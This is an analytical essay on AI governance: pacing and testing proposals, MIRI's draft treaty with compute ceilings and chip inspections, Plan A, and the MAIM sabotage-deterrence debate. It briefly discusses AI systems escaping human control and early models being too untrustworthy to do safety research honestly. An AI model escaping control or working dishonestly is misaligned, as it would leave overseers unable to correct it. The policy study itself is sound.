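Outside auditors with nearly the same access as employees would enforce all these regimes. They could check a company's claims against its computing records and interview staff, who would need legal protection if they reported violations. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require some form of pacing now, with little preparation, though some of the proposals may need an act of Congress. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits are worthwhile yet, but agree that they should be in place by the time companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

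### Testing before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes regulating frontier models roughly as the United States regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of training compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be government officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment.

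The amount of computation used for a model determines whether someone must test it, and the test results determine whether the government may stop it. The weather model would pass and go on sale. The rival that used a thirtieth of the computation might still go untested if the threshold were too high.

In that essay, the government's power begins at deployment, so a developer could still use a failed model for research unless the rule also covered internal deployment. Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November 2026 would let the government block training as well as deployment, and would add a waiting period. Blocking training could prevent a dangerous model from being completed, but officials would need grounds for the decision before the model was finished or even started. The most obvious evidence is results from the previous model, which are less useful the larger the jump to the next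 one.

Unlike Sanders and Casar, Amodei does not ask in the essay for a permanent ban on any kind of system. He thinks models may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need harsher rules, but he would not write those rules yet. Sanders objects to waiting, and told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control.

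### Regulatory capture and political misuse

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is most likely where officials have to exercise judgement. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press risk assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Amodei's private testers could have a similar problem if developers chose and paid them, because a strict tester might lose customers. His answer is government authorisation and inspection, which would work only if the inspectors were independent. Charters also risk favouring large companies, which can afford lawyers and tests that small ones cannot.

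A government could also use these powers against a company it disliked. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly people suspect this when officials act by private letter. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department could refuse a company the charter it needed to stay in the business. Amodei would limit the blocking power to his four risks and add safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such safeguards depend on courts being able to act before a delayed product loses its market.

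The AI Futures Project's stronger argument for fixed shares of computing power is that they apply equally to every frontier company, and records can prove it if an official ignores a violation. A biased risk estimate is much harder to expose, because the assessor can always call it an honest judgement. The group's preferred regime targets dangerous models most precisely but gives the most discretion to a corrupt or hostile government. Fixed shares are safer to entrust to officials, but they slow safe and unsafe work alike.

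### Losing ground to China

The most common objection to any of these laws is that American companies would stop while Chinese companies continued. Casar said some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause for this reason unless it comes with an international agreement. Sanders replies that the United States and China can negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere.

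The AI Futures Project argues that a domestic limit would be worthwhile even without an international agreement. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods and would then have less to copy. American companies also cannot yet protect their weights from a determined foreign state, so China might steal the best model of a developer that raced ahead. Time spent on security could leave the United States with a larger lead later.

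These are reasonable arguments, but the one-year figure is the AI Futures Project's own estimate, and it would shrink if Chinese developers depended less on American work than the group believes. The group's reply also assumes that Washington could lift the limits if China were about to overtake. Officials could adjust a pause or a minimum share, but Congress would have to repeal a permanent ban when both the danger and the pressure to compete were greatest. The group estimates that a country acting alone can gain about a year, so a ban meant to last longer needs China's agreement.

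## Could an international ban be verified and enforced?

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would stop developing superintelligence and lead a coalition to stop everyone else. The draft gives numbers for most of its limits. The researchers call these numbers best guesses that need more study, but the numbers are precise enough for anyone to work out what a violator could achieve.

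They propose a worldwide coalition because they expect anything smaller to fail quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

### Limits on training

The draft regulates training runs by their total number of operations. A developer can do a run of up to 10²² operations without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and give it the code and supervised access to the data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the inspectorate can order a pause if the model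 shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

Under the ban, training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal. The limit for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³ operations, because many powerful models are already public. The inspectorate can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The main ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and would have violated the ceiling. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because methods will have improved by the time any treaty takes effect.

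### A cluster just under the size limit

Developers could ignore the ceiling if nobody knew they had the chips. The draft therefore requires every country to register all clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly equivalent to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or work together over a network.

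Suppose someone owns exactly 16 H100s and trains on them in secret. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that developers often use for training. Real runs waste much of that capacity, so assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that half of it does useful work. The cluster then performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, and it would reach

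- 10²² operations, where reporting becomes compulsory, in 7.3 days;
- 10²³, the ceiling for further training of an existing model, in 73 days;
- 10²⁴, the ceiling for a new model, in 731 days, or two years.

At the higher precision that developers used more in the past, each of these times would double. Scher and colleagues conclude that training a prohibited new model on unregistered chips would be somewhat impractical. But a small group could download a powerful public model and exceed the limit on further training in 73 days, without owning enough chips to have to register them.

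Four such groups could do in six months what would take one group two years, if they could train a single model across their four sites. Ordinary internet connections make that difficult today, which is one reason the draft also bans research on ways to do it.

### How better algorithms lower the barrier

The calculation assumes that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, from research on language models, that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, developers could train more and more capable models without exceeding the 10²⁴ ceiling.

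| Years of progress | Operations needed to match today's 10²⁴ model | Time on 16 H100s | Size limit that would keep the time at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 731 days | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 0.07 |

In just over four years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model without having to report the run. A frontier model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the ceiling in less than five years.

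Regulators could lower the size limit, but after four years it would be a fifth of an H100 chip's capacity. An H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so regulators would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and don't think it would be right.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would shorten the two-year run to about 100 days, perhaps with no warning. But the historical rate of progress comes from a period when researchers had more computing power each year to test ideas. Limits on large runs would probably slow progress somewhat, even if research remained legal.

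### Restricting research

To stop the erosion, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers training across scattered sites and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The inspectorate would classify each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

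The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Verification would depend mainly on monitoring people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work, and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. The two countries' intelligence services could plausibly track a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know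 the basics. A few researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers could work for years before anyone noticed.

### What inspectors could observe

Chips are easier to track than ideas because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and track them to a registered site. China's chip supply chain is growing, so inspectors would need access there too.

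Most existing AI chips are in large data centres, which are hard to hide. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, and 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. A government could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all smelters.

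Smaller clusters are harder to find but also take longer to do anything illegal. The timetable in the draft's appendix reflects this.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for monitoring | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
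| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, black-market investigations, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, black-market investigations, whistleblowers |

For clusters of 1,000 or fewer, the target is about as long as the cluster would need to finish a prohibited run. The main text is stricter and gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. If the appendix is right about how long the smallest clusters take to find, many countries would miss that deadline without meaning to cheat.

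After inspectors locate the chips, they still have to find out what they are being used for. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check that the results match. With current methods, training needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also install slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off.

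It is much harder to tell whether someone is using a finished model for banned research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this difficulty mattered less because models did not seem able to advance AI research much. Models have improved considerably since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need to monitor their use as well as their training.

Chips might eventually have built-in hardware that monitors their use. The draft cites an estimate that monitoring hardware that could resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the agreement needs on-site inspectors.

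The weakest part of the inspection system is the political approval that challenge inspections require. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus before the host has to open the site within 24 hours. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so as written, each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations and receive all of the inspectorate's data, so the other side would still have some information after a veto, but it might be unable to confirm a suspicion.

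### How long a secret project would need

Some chips are probably already missing from any official record. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range so wide that it suggests any count of hidden chips would be rough.

The AI Futures Project has designed an agreement between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gives an unofficial account of the group's estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) and a decisive advantage.

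This figure describes how long a hidden project would need to succeed. It doesn't measure how long the project would stay hidden, which depends on defectors and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large efforts, but they don't estimate how many years that would take.

The training ceiling would not stop a state that hid even a small share of its chips. Suppose a country had two million H100-equivalents and hid 30,000 of them. On the assumptions used above, the hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than ten hours and complete a run of 2 × 10²⁶ in 78 days. The estimate of more than a decade must therefore depend on how much research is still needed to get from such a model to superintelligence, which nobody has measured. It also depends on the 98.5% figure. If the upper figure for smuggled chips is correct and most of them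 stayed hidden, the secret project could have 30 times as many chips as in this example.

### The precedent of the nuclear test bans

Negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they were much less sure they could detect those. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, but smaller ones remained legal.

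An AI treaty could follow this example and ban only large training runs. It would need fewer inspectors and no interviews with scientists, and would lead to fewer disputes over violations that neither side could prove.

But after 1963 both superpowers moved their tests underground and continued to develop weapons. A treaty covering only large training runs would give AI developers the same reason to turn to better algorithms. Underground testing did not make atmospheric explosions harder to detect, but better algorithms would shrink dangerous training runs until they were too small to find. The treaty might work for a few years, though it would detect fewer of these runs each year. That is a strong reason to restrict research as well, even though verification would be poor. Governments that find such restrictions unacceptable could still sign the narrower treaty, provided they used the few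 years it gave them.

### The Compute Pause Button and Plan A

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent training above a limit by building the limit into the hardware. For example, chips might stop working without a valid licence or be unable to exceed a set number of operations. A registry would track chips from factory to user, and export controls and production quotas would restrict the supply.

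They compare the hardware limits to income tax that an employer withholds from wages, and later inspections to a tax audit. Withholding is more reliable because nobody has to catch cheating afterwards. But they admit that several of the mechanisms, especially those that modify hardware, are not ready to use. An agreement that had to begin next year would therefore still need inspectors.

The listed mechanisms leave research unrestricted, but an expert panel would lower the computing limit as methods improved. Each new model that matched an older one with less computation would be evidence for a reduction. This would avoid policing scientists, but the panel could act only after progress had happened, and a few years of reductions would bring the limit down to the level of ordinary computers.

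Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. According to *Executive summary*, an outside summary of the plan, the United States and China first declare their computing power and stop all new training, probably by limiting chips to running finished models. They resume training after a long negotiation, under a rule of "Total Research Transparency" that requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

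Both governments then raise a shared limit on capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them under tight security to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than the group expects it to without an agreement.

Transparency would make it harder for a company to gain a secret lead and would let each government see what the other's researchers were doing, but it would also give a hidden project access to the best published methods. Scher and colleagues' proposal would stop researchers from developing those methods, which would protect better against hidden chips but require far more control over scientists.

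The two groups also disagree about whether AI systems can safely do most of the research on AI safety. Scher and colleagues call this "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it, and would rather halt for decades if necessary. Plan A argues that expert-level systems could be contained well enough to do honest work, and that a halt meant to last decades would probably collapse sooner. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If a halt collapsed, the race could restart with better chips and algorithms than before.

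### Acting against violators and outsiders

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could keep their chips under supervision, which would give most countries a reason to join. If a country still seemed to be building superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

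As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes against the facilities involved. The attacking state would need credible evidence, and would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. States can attempt sabotage without a treaty, but under this one they would have agreed in advance when it was justified.

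Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. That promise doesn't bind countries outside the agreement, which are the most likely targets of an attack under the draft. It would also be hard to keep if the violator were the United States or China. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself.

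### Two governments in charge

Many other countries would object to how much power the treaty gives the United States and China. Other members could only make recommendations, while those two could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other. Their inspectors would decide which medium-sized models anyone in the world may train. A government could also use the same system at home to watch its scientists or deny computing power to its critics.

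Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement carries this risk, but consider the alternative worse. They argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, if anyone could control it at all. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who expects it to take 50 years would be accepting a large surveillance system now to prevent a much more distant concentration of power. Adding more countries to the Executive Council would make it fairer, but each new member could veto inspections and amendments.

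### Ending the ban

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed on how to control superintelligence, and a single monitored project could build it cautiously. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the distribution of power. Either country could keep the ban in place by insisting that one condition remained unmet, and the country behind in AI would have a motive to do so.

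A member can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling every cluster larger than 16 H100s and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms make it hard for a country to join, build up chips under the treaty's protection, and then leave. They would also make any government hesitate to join, since it could not withdraw from a bad agreement without losing most of its AI industry.

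A government might ignore the terms, as North Korea did when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the most warning, because a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would also lose the use of existing AI.

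The summary of Plan A describes a threat of "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", meant to keep progress reversible. If the threat worked, a failed deal would leave both sides with less computing power to race with. But each side would have to believe that the other would destroy its own chips, or let someone else destroy them, just when trust had broken down.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

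Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign. MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a near miss produces it. This is true of some treaties, but that is no reason to expect one before the technology makes verification too difficult.

Plan A argues that China would have a reason to accept the deal, because it is behind and the deal would guarantee it a tie. In a reply to the critical post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, someone on the Plan A side conceded that this argument weakens if China catches up, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. At any given time, though, the argument applies only to the country that is behind. The leader also has to agree, and would probably do so only if it feared the technology more than it valued its lead.

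The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement a day later, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump had spoken in favour of superintelligence at the United Nations only three days before the American announcement.

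MIRI sketches a path to its treaty that starts with joint declarations and research on verification. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs come next, followed by negotiations on limits and joint tests of inspections. The September announcements fit the early part of that path. Advance notice would be a modest next step, since both governments could give it without letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

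## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to stop a rival state's project?

The threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could in principle restrain a state that has signed no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. Critics at several research institutes doubted that the threat would work, and some doubted that anyone should rely on it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

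### Why a state would fear a rival's superintelligence

If the racing state kept control of its superintelligence, it would have superhuman scientists and engineers and could field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Some of those weapons might disable an opponent's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use the system peacefully would reassure Russia, for example. If the state lost control, the system would endanger everyone, including the state's allies. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project even if it can't tell which outcome is more likely.

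In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, questioned this premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to strike back. A state that expects to stay close behind has little reason to risk a war.

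The reply is that a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability. Sam Altman has raised the possibility of AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. Theft would still help the follower, but only while it could keep stealing the newest models and had enough chips to run them.

Deterrence depends on what the rival's government believes about superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay that lays out the arguments on each side, Delaney writes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might not notice the danger until it was too late to threaten sabotage. He still thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had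 superintelligence.

### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the responses as a ladder. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The racing state could back down at any step, and the attacker could see whether a mild attack was enough before trying a more severe one.

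Delaney's longer list includes hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating leading researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the more violent methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja think several measures would make this arrangement more stable. Governments would explain which activities they would attack and how strongly, and would keep discussing the limits as the technology changed. They would also accept inspections and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways a rival might see as preparation for a race. Delaney adds two measures for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race: putting data centres far from cities and military bases, so an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so rivals could see what a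 project was doing.

Under these measures, a government would leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack by its main adversary. Weak security would also help criminals and other states steal model weights. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay who defends MAIM says stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. Theft may reduce the fear of domination, but the original project continues and there are then two copies of a dangerous model.

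### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects and will have strong reasons to do so, whatever anyone thinks of the idea. The recommendation is that governments should preserve this mutual vulnerability and build rules around it. Wildeford and Delaney criticized the original paper for blurring the two. A campaign page from the Center for AI Safety explicitly recommends MAIM, saying policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

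Someone could agree that sabotage is likely without accepting the recommendation. If China is likely to sabotage American projects, the United States could respond by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

Delaney tries to quantify the prediction. Besides the 70% chance that China would expect to lose its power, he gives a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate would raise the result to 39%, so people who disagree only slightly about each step can reach very different results.

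Whether MAIM is desirable depends on judgements about safety research and nuclear war. Delaney compares a nuclear war started by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Someone might accept a serious risk of conflict to get a long delay if they think safety research has little chance without one, but not if they expect the research to succeed anyway or think a nuclear war would ruin the long-term future.

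If states already have such strong reasons for sabotage, it is odd that they don't seem to act on them. In MIRI's April 2025 essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis asked why there were no visible threats or attacks beyond export controls. Perhaps no government yet thought a rival was close enough to justify them. Trump has since voiced support for superintelligence at the United Nations, which is hard to reconcile with a threat against anyone who builds it, but the US or China could use their new channel for AI incidents to warn the other.

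### Two conditions for deterrence

The threat works only if racing would cost the racer more than it expects to gain, and if carrying out the threat would cost the threatener less than letting the rival succeed. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage would stop the project, *G* the racer's gain if it succeeds, and *C* its loss if it is stopped, compared with never having raced. If the racer is sure that an attack will come, it should hold back when

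*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *C*).

The same threshold appears in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a general model of how coalitions deter attacks. In that model, an adversary attacks when the chance of a response is below the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the cost.

For the threatener, let *L* be the loss it expects if it does nothing, and *K* the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage prevents the loss with probability *p*, so the threatener should act only when

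*K* < *p* × *L*.

An invented example shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose *G* is 100, *C* is 60 and *K* is 25. The threatener sees an even chance that a completed project would cause it a loss of 100, so *L* is 50.

| Chance that sabotage works | Racer's expected gain | Racer's expected loss | Loss that sabotage prevents | Cost of sabotage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55 | 27 | 22.5 | 25 | The racer goes ahead and the rival does nothing |
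| 60% | 40 | 36 | 30 | 25 | The racer goes ahead and the rival attacks |
| 65% | 35 | 39 | 32.5 | 25 | The racer holds back and there is no attack |

As sabotage's chance of success rises from 60% to 65%, the outcome changes from an attack to a peaceful halt. Neither government could estimate that chance so precisely, and they might disagree. If the rival put it at 65% but the racer put it at 60%, the racer would go ahead and the rival would attack. The racer must also allow for the possibility that the rival is bluffing. If it thought sabotage would work 70% of the time but saw only an 80% chance that the rival would try, the combined chance would be 56%, and it would race.

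The size of the prize matters at least as much. MIRI points out that a government might see superintelligence as the only way to avoid being dominated. If that raised *G* to 1,000, sabotage would have to work 94% of the time to deter the government. To bring the threshold back to 62.5%, the government's loss would have to rise from 60 to 600.

Destroying the project could hardly impose a loss that large. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes the unwanted action likely to fail, from punishment, which makes the other side suffer even if the action succeeds. MIRI argues that sabotage probably can't guarantee enough denial, so MAIM would come to depend on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Punishment is more likely than denial to start a wider war. A government that dislikes risk might still hold back when the calculation slightly favours racing, but the fear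 of being second could also make it accept risks it would normally refuse.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American institute known for its work on military strategy, had raised a related problem in March 2025 in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that halting a project would be about as bad for a state as being attacked, since it would lose the programme either way. This makes *C* very small in the formula. If *C* were 5, sabotage would need to work more than 95% of the time.

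Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even if the racing state ignored it. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions. The threat might also persuade it to choose a less dangerous method than fully automated research. These are good reasons to expect some slowdown, but they don't show that a determined state would stop, although Hendrycks and Khoja believe that in practice no state would continue regardless of the consequences.

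A threat can also be strong enough to discourage a calculating government but too weak to stop one that goes ahead anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* models monitoring under an agreement rather than sabotage. In its main example, a 32% chance of detection makes secret development no more attractive than compliance. But a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, and reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Even in that model, both countries might race if each expected the other to.

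### Retaliation and preventive sabotage

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. MAD threatens punishment after the feared event. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows in a simple formula why this discourages a first strike. The prize that would make a strike worthwhile is

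(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of attacking in any case. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a 90% chance of disarming the enemy makes a strike worthwhile for a prize of about 122. At 10%, the prize would have to be 9,100.

The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, offers no such protection. A winner that controlled its AI would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not strike back. If the winner lost control, the loser would be ruined too. A state that fears either outcome has to act before it happens.

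Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. On this basis they reject much of Wildeford and Delaney's case against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, both researchers at IAPS, listed features that make MAD work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and weapons that survive to retaliate, and found most of them missing or doubtful in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker, because the prospect of anonymous sabotage can also make a project look like a bad investment.

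They are right about that, but acting first creates difficulties that retaliation does not. A state that strikes first has to rely on a forecast instead of responding to something that has already happened. If it strikes too early, it may destroy an ordinary commercial project and start a conflict for nothing. If it waits too long, it loses to its rival. The state it attacks also still has all its nuclear weapons. Anonymous sabotage is a poor way to bargain, too, because a government whose training run fails for no known reason doesn't learn what it would have to give up to prevent the next failure.

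Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to keep the peace for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with better verification.

### Choosing a red line

A red line is the action that would trigger a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He expects such research to take months to produce superintelligence and to be noticeable from outside. MIRI thinks a red line there would be far too late. If the research went faster than expected, a rival might have only days or weeks to detect it, decide what to do and attack.

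The racer could also approach the line gradually, with AI systems doing a little more of the research each month and no single change large enough to justify an attack. Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible doesn't solve the problem, because those abilities develop along with ordinary programming skills. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies, when even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do and better tools can make a model more capable after its training ends.

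Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the red line, but can get them only by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. The state could instead threaten to attack something visible, such as an ordinary data centre, unless the rival agreed to inspections, but the rival would probably regard that as blackmail.

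Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact to deter a rival. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test which attacks would qualify. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which would probably use its aircraft more aggressively if NATO countries had promised never to shoot one down. Talks could clarify the limits over time, and if talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the rival where the limits are.

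Vague threats can deter, but if automated research increases gradually, the two sides may disagree about whether there is anything to respond to. By contrast, when a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, both know that something has happened. The victim of a small attack could also misread it, for example as espionage or the start of a larger attack.

MIRI would set the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. States can detect both through satellites and sales records, and would have time to respond. But MAIM would then be close to the treaty limits that Scher and colleagues propose, enforced by threats. The earlier line would also delay many useful applications of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines might be necessary, and think that MAIM's inspections would help states to enforce them.

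### Would a state carry out the threat?

The threat of sabotage can stop a project only if the state running it believes that its rival is able and willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think the ability already exists, because frontier projects depend on huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with poor security. MIRI expects that most attacks would only slow a project. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI work, but even missile strikes never stopped that work. The length of the delay would depend on how much of the project the attacker can find and how quickly the owner can rebuild.

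Willingness to carry out the threat may be harder to demonstrate. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China might be deterred from carrying out a threat of sabotage. Its leaders could decide that possible domination by American AI was better than a nuclear war now.

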